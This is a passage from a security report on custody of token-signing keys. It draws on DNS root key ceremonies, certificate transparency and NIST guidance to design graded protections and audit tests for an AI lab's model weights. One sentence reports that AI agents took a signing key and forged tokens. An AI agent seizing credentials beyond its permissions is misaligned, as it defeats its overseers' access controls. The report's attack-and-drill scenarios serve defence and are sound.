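Each crypto officer has a physical key to a safe deposit box containing an activation credential. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. They insert their credentials one at a time, and enough of them must stay while the HSM is active. The policy also sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it. The protection comes from the locked boxes and the people watching, and an officer could forget a secret PIN.

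ICANN estimates the chance of a dishonest group filling the necessary roles at less than one in a million, if 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest. With one administrator and one witness, the calculation for using the key is:

```
administrator                        0.05
internal witness                     0.05
at least 1 of 2 controllers          1 − 0.95² = 0.0975
at least 1 of 2 other controllers    1 − 0.95² = 0.0975
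at least 3 of 7 crypto officers      0.00376

all together    0.00000009, or about 1 in 11 million
```

Multiplying these figures assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that one manager, with a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, could appoint accomplices to all four posts not held by crypto officers. The odds then rise to about 1 in 5,300. Most of the remaining protection comes from the crypto officers, who don't work for that manager. A lab that filled every role from its own staff would lose that protection.

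The estimate also covers only dishonesty. Somebody can still deceive seven honest people into approving the wrong thing, so the policy limits what they may sign. The root key can sign only the list of keys or a proof that its owner holds it. Before signing, ICANN must authenticate Verisign's new keys, either by tracing them to the previous set or by having recognised Verisign representatives confirm them.

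### From generation to destruction

ICANN generates each root key inside an HSM at a planned ceremony. A detailed script covers preparing the HSM, generating the key and closing the session. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) provides for external witnesses as well as staff. The HSM must have either a Level 4 certificate under the old FIPS 140-2 standard, even if that certificate is now historical, or a Level 3 certificate under FIPS 140-3. The policy also accepts a module still under review for FIPS 140-3, which is a noticeable compromise for such an important key.

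The staff then make encrypted backups for each site and put them in signed, sealed, numbered bags before anyone leaves the room. A person with a trusted role carries the bags to the other site. If ICANN loses track of a single backup on the way, it must treat the key as compromised and never use it. The key can't enter service until every backup is in its safe.

People outside ICANN hold the seven shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and recovering it takes five of them. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. Under ICANN's separation rules, nobody can hold two trusted roles, people who help control the root key can't help control Verisign's, and auditors can't help control either key.

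Staff retain a replaced key for 30 days, then must destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. The policy forbids archiving the private key, so no forgotten copy should remain like the one Larkfield found in its nightly backups. IANA also schedules the destruction of old HSMs, including two in April 2026 and two in August.

Recordings and witnesses from a generation ceremony could also have helped Microsoft test its hypothesis that an insider stole the consumer key when it was created.

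### Two changes of the root key

ICANN put the first root key into use in 2010 and planned to replace it on 11 October 2017. Resolvers had recently begun reporting which root keys they trusted, but the reports were confusing. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that some resolvers reported keys the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next, perhaps because several machines shared a network address. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators who hadn't added the new key.

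The replacement went ahead on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no problem serious enough to consider reversing the change. The delay was probably unnecessary, but nobody could have known that from the reports available in 2017.

ICANN then planned to change the key every three years, but the next change came after eight. The pandemic disrupted its ceremonies. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but retired it unused, because the manufacturer's support for the HSMs had ended and the key would have outlived them. ICANN switched to another vendor's HSMs and generated the current key in April 2024.

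ICANN published the public half of its new DNS root key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Most resolvers accept a new root key automatically, but only after it has stayed on the signed list for 30 days, so someone who briefly got a false key onto the list would not gain lasting trust. An application that fetches an identity provider's key set will trust an added key at once.

The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

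Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports a few failures from the root-zone key change. An administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu Linux could no longer look up signed domains, so email was stuck. Another user had a router whose software knew only the old key. These are individual forum posts, but they show the same problem as hand-installed SAML certificates, which is that even 21 months' notice doesn't help if nobody updates the device.

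### Too many signatures for a ceremony

The root key signs far less often than a token-signing key. If Larkfield's main cluster issued 30,000 tokens an hour and three officers each spent one minute approving every token, the lab would need 1,500 officers working without a break, and they would soon approve everything without reading it.

The work around the key is much easier to copy:

| Practice at the DNS root | For Larkfield's token-signing keys |
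|---|---|
| Generating keys from a script, before outside witnesses | Transfers; one ceremony a quarter could make the next key for each of its four staff groups |
| Sealed backups with a divided right to restore them | Transfers if the lab needs a backup |
| Several people to administer an HSM | Transfers |
| Witnessed destruction of old keys | Transfers, but needn't wait for the next quarterly ceremony |
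| Several people present for every signature | Doesn't transfer |
| An HSM locked away between uses | Doesn't transfer to a key that signs logins |
| Ceremonies planned a month ahead | Doesn't transfer to an emergency |
| Published procedures | Transfers in part, since details of the lab's layout could help a thief |

The strongest objection to ceremonies is that they bring back the manual work that rotation is supposed to avoid. ICANN missed its three-year target by five years despite having trained staff and a public timetable. Larkfield should therefore generate several keys at each ceremony and let software put them into service on schedule. If a ceremony were cancelled, the software would use the spare keys instead of leaving an old key in place.

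A hosted provider with 100,000 separate customer keys can't hold a ceremony for each one. It could hold ceremonies only for setting up its HSMs and for the master key that encrypts the customer keys, and let the HSMs generate customer keys automatically. Someone still has to check that the automatic process makes keys with the right attributes.

### A ceremony key that signs the key set

Larkfield could also copy the root's division of signing between two keys. An offline key, used only in ceremonies, would sign the key set, and the online keys in that set would sign tokens. An intruder who took over the web server that publishes the key set could then no longer add their own key, because they couldn't sign the altered set.

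This works only where the relying party checks the signature on the list. Larkfield could build that check into its gateway in front of the weight store, but it can't add it to the cloud provider's token service. A thief who has already copied an online key can also keep using it until the lab publishes a new list without that key.

If the gateway accepts a signed list for three months, an intruder can also serve it last month's copy, which still includes a key that Larkfield has since withdrawn. The DNS root limits this risk by making each signature on its list valid for at most 21 days. At each quarterly ceremony, Larkfield could sign a series of lists, each valid for only a day or two, and then publish them in turn.

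Under the root's policy, ICANN need only be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice, but a thief who steals a token-signing key could do the damage in an afternoon, so emergencies need preparation. At each ceremony, Larkfield could sign a second series of lists containing only spare keys and lock them in a safe. If a working key were stolen, two people could open the safe and publish the right emergency list within minutes. The gateway must then reject any list from the ordinary series, or the thief could keep serving one until it expired.

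ICANN did something similar during the pandemic. On 7 April 2020, it changed its policy to allow extra signatures made further in advance, and on 23 April it held a ceremony that covered three quarters instead of one. It held another three-quarter ceremony in February 2021 and didn't hold the next until October. Signatures made so early are worth stealing, so the policy requires ICANN to withhold the extra ones and guard them until they are needed.

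### Logging every certificate in public

Key ceremonies don't reveal what an authority's online systems sign between ceremonies, such as the fraudulent certificates at DigiNotar. Certificate transparency exposes such misuse by recording website certificates in public logs that anyone can search. Google, for example, can watch the logs for certificates in its name and investigate any it didn't request.

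Major browsers reject a public certificate that lacks evidence that it was logged, so a forger can't simply skip logging. The forger can still submit a false certificate to a log, and browsers may accept it until somebody notices and the authority revokes it. The method therefore depends on website owners watching the logs.

The logs use a hash tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains at the top. Changing or deleting any entry changes the top hash. The operator can prove that an entry is in the tree by supplying only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, which is 20 hashes for a million entries. Outside observers compare top hashes over time to check that the operator hasn't rewritten the log or shown different versions to different people.

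Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, plans to build this into issuance. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the authority signs a batch of certificates at once and each certificate includes a proof that it belongs to the batch. Let's Encrypt aims to have a test system in late 2026 and a production system in 2027. It is making the change mainly to reduce size, because the five signatures and two public keys in a typical secure connection would take more than 10 kilobytes in post-quantum form.

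### Could tokens have a public log?

An identity provider could put the hash of every token into a Merkle tree and publish the top hash once a second. Each token would reach the relying party with a proof that it was in the tree, and the relying party would reject any token without a valid proof. At 20,000 tokens a second, each proof would need 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. Logins would take up to a second longer, and they would stop if relying parties couldn't fetch the latest top hash.

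The log would have to hide who was signing in. Recording only a token's hash might not be enough, because somebody who could guess all of the token's fields could compute the hash and confirm the guess. A long random identifier in each token prevents that. Outsiders could still see how many people signed in each second, which might reveal when a company was handling an emergency.

Watching the log is harder than watching for certificates. Google knows which certificates it has requested, but Larkfield can't recognise a forged login from a hash. The provider would have to label each entry with the customer's name and give the customer the matching login record. Someone would also have to check the entries quickly, because an attacker can do damage with a forged token in minutes, while a fraudulent certificate often has to last long enough for the attacker to intercept people's connections.

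A private log for the weight store is more realistic. Larkfield's gateway handles about 5,000 tokens a day, so an outside organisation could run the log and return a signed receipt for each token. The gateway would admit only tokens with receipts. The log would accept submissions only from the identity provider, which would authenticate with a credential stored separately from the signing key, so someone who had copied only the signing key couldn't get a receipt. An intruder who controlled the provider's issuing software could get a receipt, but couldn't later delete the log entry to hide the forged token from Larkfield.

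## Setting a custody standard for a frontier lab and auditing it

Larkfield has to decide which protections to require for keys that can give access to its weights, and how an auditor can check that those protections work. NIST's rules for federal systems are a good starting point, but NIST wrote them for government data, so a lab has to work out how they apply to model weights.

### What NIST requires

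In November 2023, NIST responded to attacks that used forged tokens by adding a control for identity providers, IA-13, to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The basic control requires an organisation to manage identities and access rights through identity providers. The organisation defines its own policy and methods, so it could write a weak policy and still claim to follow the control.

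Three enhancements to IA-13 require signing keys to be "generated, managed, and protected from disclosure and misuse", relying parties to verify a token's source and integrity before granting access, and the organisation to limit and revoke tokens. NIST ties a key's protection to what the key gives access to, so Larkfield's build system key needs the same protection as the key for staff logins.

The NIST guidance on applying IA-13 is more specific. Galluzzo and Regenscheid use "must" for anything an organisation has to do to claim conformance, and "should" for what NIST prefers but doesn't require. They sort systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a breach could do.

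After nearly 250 public comments, NIST made the advice on protecting keys in its final guidelines less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*. The table compares the draft with the final version, as described in Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* and Mascellino's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (2026).

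| | Draft, December 2025 | Final, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage, moderate impact and above | Must use hardware, which can be a confidential virtual machine | Must use hardware or other isolated storage, with no lasting copy on the servers that use the key |
| Signing, high impact | Must use an HSM | Must happen in isolation, but a protected execution environment or remote signing service will do |
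| Usage period | Should be at most 30 days, 3 months or 1 year, depending on who hosts the system and shares the key | Should be at most 90 days for high impact and under a year for the rest |
| Token lifetime | Should be at most an hour | Should be at most an hour |
| Token with no audience | Relying party must reject it | Relying party must reject it |

The new usage periods are stricter for some organisations and looser for others. An agency that runs its own high-impact system could previously use a signing key for a year and can now use it for only 90 days. A hosted provider that shares one key among many customers could previously use it for 30 days and can now use it for at least 90, even though a key stolen from that provider would do the most damage.

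Dropping the HSM requirement is defensible, because DigiNotar had an HSM and the intruder was able to use it. But "otherwise isolated" storage is a broad term that could include confidential virtual machines, which physical attacks such as TEE.fail have broken. A lab that expects state attackers should keep the draft's stricter rule.

The final guidance also applies to tokens that AI agents use, but NIST and CISA are still writing guidelines on the wider risks of giving agents access. A lab shouldn't wait for them, because OpenAI's agents have already taken a signing key and forged tokens with it.

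SP 800-63C-4, the federation volume of the federal Digital Identity Guidelines (Temoshok et al.), has been final since July 2025. It requires a second authenticator at its highest level. This can stop a forged token, but it confirms the same user again and doesn't involve a second person.

FedRAMP is the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. The executive order that led to NIST's guidance also kept plans to update FedRAMP, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say a provider may align its service with FedRAMP's impact levels, but each agency must still assess its own risk. A FedRAMP approval therefore isn't enough to show Larkfield who can use its vendor's signing key, so the auditor should ask separately for the evidence on IA-13.

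### What AI security standards leave open

The usual starting point for AI labs is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. The third covers criminal groups and insiders, the fourth covers routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth covers those states' top-priority operations. The levels don't specify who should hold an identity provider's key or how quickly a lab must be able to withdraw it.

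The labs' public commitments also don't cover who holds the token-signing keys. A lab could keep promises like Anthropic's and OpenAI's about physical security keys and second-person approval and still have a working signing key in a backup that eleven people can read.

### A graded standard

Larkfield could set two grades of custody, roughly matching RAND's third and fourth levels. Grade 2 includes every grade 1 requirement that it does not replace.

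| | Grade 1: criminals and insiders | Grade 2: routine state operations |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A named owner, and a list of every person and agent able to copy the key or get it to sign | Its own administrators, separate from corporate IT |
| Hardware | Isolated storage, with no lasting copy on the signing server | A non-extractable key that an HSM generates and uses |
| Control of use | Only the signing service can request signatures, up to a daily limit | The signing service writes each token and checks proof of the login or program start |
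| Scope | One environment | Only systems that lead to the weights |
| Rotation | Every 90 days | Every 30 days |
| Detection | Alerts for retired keys, wrong audiences and overlong tokens | Every token used at the weight store matched to a login or program start within 15 minutes |
| Backup | Encrypted, with a reviewed list of who can restore it | No backup, but a spare key in a second HSM |
| Emergency withdrawal | All access through the key ends within an hour | All access ends within 15 minutes |

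The withdrawal limits depend on how fast a thief could copy the model's weights. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy 18 per cent of a two-terabyte model in an hour. A lab with faster connections needs shorter limits.

A third grade, for defending against attackers who make the lab a top priority, would add an approval that doesn't depend on the identity provider.

Each requirement needs a test the lab could fail, because documents usually show only what the lab intended. In the next table, "draft" and "final" refer to NIST's guidance, and "inferred" marks items that come from the attacks and calculations in earlier sections rather than from a standard.

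| | Evidence | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Access lists for the server, HSM and backups | Someone not on the list tries to copy the key or get a test token signed | Draft: key inventory and list of backup recipients. Inferred: who can get it to sign |
| Hardware | The key's attributes, read from the HSM | An administrator tries to export a dummy key made with the same script | Final: isolation. Draft: HSM. Inferred: non-extractable |
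| Control of use | The signing service's code and request log | A login server submits finished claims for a made-up administrator | IA-13: protection from misuse. Inferred: the method |
| Scope | A list of what accepts the key | The auditor presents test tokens to every relying party | Draft and final: narrow scope. Inferred: a key for weights alone |
| Rotation | Dated copies of the key set | A token signed before the change, but dated after it, arrives once the old key is gone | Final: 90 days. Inferred: 30 days for this use |
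| Detection | Alerts and how staff resolved them | The HSM signs a test token that the issuing software never logged | Draft: monitoring. Inferred: the deadline |
| Backup | Sealed-bag numbers and restore records | One cardholder too few tries to restore the key | Draft: encryption and control. Inferred: no backup in grade 2 |
| Emergency withdrawal | Times from the last drill | A program keeps reading a decoy file while staff withdraw the key | Draft: ability to end sessions. Inferred: the limits |

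All these tests should use a made-up account that can open only a decoy file. For the rotation test, the weight store has to record why it refused the token. If it refused because the account lacked permission, the auditor doesn't know whether the store still accepts the old key.

The detection test needs a log entry for each token, but the final guidance forbids logging the tokens themselves. Logging a hash of each token satisfies both requirements.

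The idea for the withdrawal test comes from a security newsletter, *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026), which recommends measuring the time from the revocation command to the final denied access. This is a better measure than the time it takes to issue the command because, according to the draft, revocation can't always take effect everywhere immediately when relying parties check tokens themselves.

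The auditor should also look for other credentials that a forger could have created before losing access. Wes describes a CISA exercise in which testers used a stolen refresh token to create a new application credential, which still worked after the victim responded. The drill should therefore include an attempt to create an application credential with the made-up account, and the auditor should check whether that credential still works afterwards.

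### Two failures at Larkfield

Larkfield's platform team has replaced the main cluster's key with one in an HSM and expects grade 2. The documents appear to support that grade. The HSM's records show that the key was never extractable, the key set changes every 30 days, and the eleven people who can read the archive no longer have a copy of the cluster's key.

The auditor then asks one of the six platform engineers to get a token signed for a training program that never started. The engineer logs in to the signing server, finds the server's HSM password, and sends the HSM a hash. The HSM signs it, and the token opens the decoy file. The daily signature count shows one signature too many, but nobody reads it until the following week.

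The key therefore fails even grade 1 on control of use. The team moves the signing service to a server that the six engineers can't log in to, and has the service check the cluster's start records before it signs a token. An engineer could still start a real program to read the weights, but doing so would leave a record.

The second failure is in the staff login path. At 08:58, the made-up researcher exchanges a staff token for the role that reads weights, and a program starts reading the decoy file every ten seconds. At 09:00, the auditor announces that someone has stolen the identity provider's key. By 09:04, staff have removed the provider from the cloud account's trusted issuers and reported that the key no longer works.

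The program keeps reading until 16:58, when its eight-hour role session expires. A thief could have copied the whole model by then. Larkfield adds a rule that lets staff cut off every role session that began before a chosen time. In the next drill, the last successful read is at 09:07.

A key's overall grade should be its lowest result, since a thief needs only one weakness. The same applies to a path with several keys. If the identity provider's key is grade 2 but the provider accepts certificates from an authority whose key is grade 1, the whole path is grade 1.

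### Better custody or a separate approval

Larkfield could spend its next million dollars on protecting its identity roots further, or on making sure that no single signature can release the weights.

Better custody protects everything that relies on the keys, including source code, email and the model weights. It also doesn't depend on people paying attention, as manual approval does. Approvers who see a hundred requests a day soon approve them by habit, and one careless approval is enough for a thief.

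But custody can fail in ways the owner never discovers. Microsoft, for example, still doesn't know how it lost its consumer key. NCC Group's *State of the art of private key security in blockchain ops* recommends requiring several secure enclaves (protected areas inside processors) in different places to sign together if extracting one enclave's secrets would be "game over". The advice is for cryptocurrency, where a thief's transfer is usually irreversible, and a lab can't get stolen weights back either.

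Splitting a key among enclaves doesn't help if they all trust the same login server, so the approval has to rely on evidence that doesn't come from that server. The approval system would have its own administrators and keep its own list of approvers' physical security keys. The weight store would release weights only with a signed approval for that specific request.

Some invented figures show when a separate approval system is worth more than better custody. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance each year of forging a token that reaches the weights, and better custody would cut that to 0.5 per cent. Larkfield could instead add an approval system that the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of beating in a separate attack. Suppose also that one time in ten, the break-in that gives the attacker the identity root also gives them the approval system.

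```
better custody       2% ÷ 4                        =  0.5% a year
separate approval    2% × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05)     =  0.29% a year
```

On these figures, the approval system is the better choice. But if the same break-in opened both systems more than about 21 per cent of the time, better custody would be preferable. The value of the second system therefore depends mostly on how separate it is from the first.

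Approvals can easily come to depend on the identity provider by accident. Suppose an approver loses her security key, and the help desk registers a new one after she logs in through the identity provider. Anyone with the token-signing key could forge that login and register their own security key as hers. The auditor should attempt this with a test token in an approver's name. The auditor should also test a token in the name of a storage administrator, who can change who reads the weights. If a forged administrator token can switch off the approval rule, the rule gives no protection against a stolen signing key.

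Training programs need a different arrangement, since people can't approve 30,000 programs an hour. Two people could approve each training run once, by signing a description of its software, the model it may load and how long it may run. Someone who stole the cluster's key could still impersonate a program in an approved run, but couldn't load a different model.

Larkfield should first bring every key on its list up to grade 1, because an easily stolen key endangers much more than the weights. After that, the separate approval is probably a better use of money than moving every key to grade 2, provided the lab can keep the two systems apart.

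### What it costs and what it can break

Most of the cost is staff. Suppose Larkfield buys four HSMs at $30,000 each and replaces them every five years. The hardware then costs $24,000 a year. Larkfield also needs two people on call at all times, which takes eight engineers if nobody is on call more than one week in four. If each engineer costs the lab $400,000 a year and spends a quarter of their time on the system, their work on it costs $800,000 a year. At 100 requests a day, with a minute each for the researcher and the approver, approvals take more than three hours of staff time a day.

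A second system also causes more outages, because researchers need both to be working. If each is available 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, Larkfield should expect about 17.5 hours a year without access to the weights, up from 8.8. Approving a training run in advance reduces the disruption, since programs that crash can reload the weights while the approval system is down.

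The lab will want emergency access for the remaining hours. If one administrator can use it alone, it becomes another identity root, and probably the easiest one to attack. Larkfield could require any three of five senior staff to use their physical security keys together, and test that two can't get in.

### What a customer can't check at a hosted provider

Larkfield's identity vendor holds the key for staff logins, so the auditor can't run half of these tests. The lab can watch the published key set, check which applications accept the key, rehearse a withdrawal in its own systems, and compare the vendor's token log with its own records. It can't verify who at the vendor can use the key, whether the HSM would export it, whether a backup exists, or whether the vendor destroyed the old key.

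NIST's final guidance makes the provider responsible for protecting signing keys, although the provider and customer have to work together when a key is stolen, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The customer therefore has to rely on the provider's word about key protection, the most important part. Providers can be wrong about their own systems, as Microsoft was when it explained the 2023 key theft.

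The auditor should therefore record such items as "unverified" rather than as passes. A vendor could make them verifiable by letting an outside auditor witness key generation and inspect the HSM's settings, and a large customer might get this into a contract. Otherwise, Larkfield shouldn't give the staff key grade 2, however good the vendor's reputation is. Requiring a separate approval to release the weights makes this less serious, because a token forged with the vendor's key would no longer be enough.

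The cloud provider's own key is harder to deal with, because the weight store accepts any access token signed with it. Larkfield could encrypt the weights before storing them and have the approval system, on the lab's own hardware, release the decryption key. Someone who forged an access token would then get only encrypted files. But if Larkfield runs the models on computers rented from the same provider, the decrypted weights will be in the memory of machines the provider controls.
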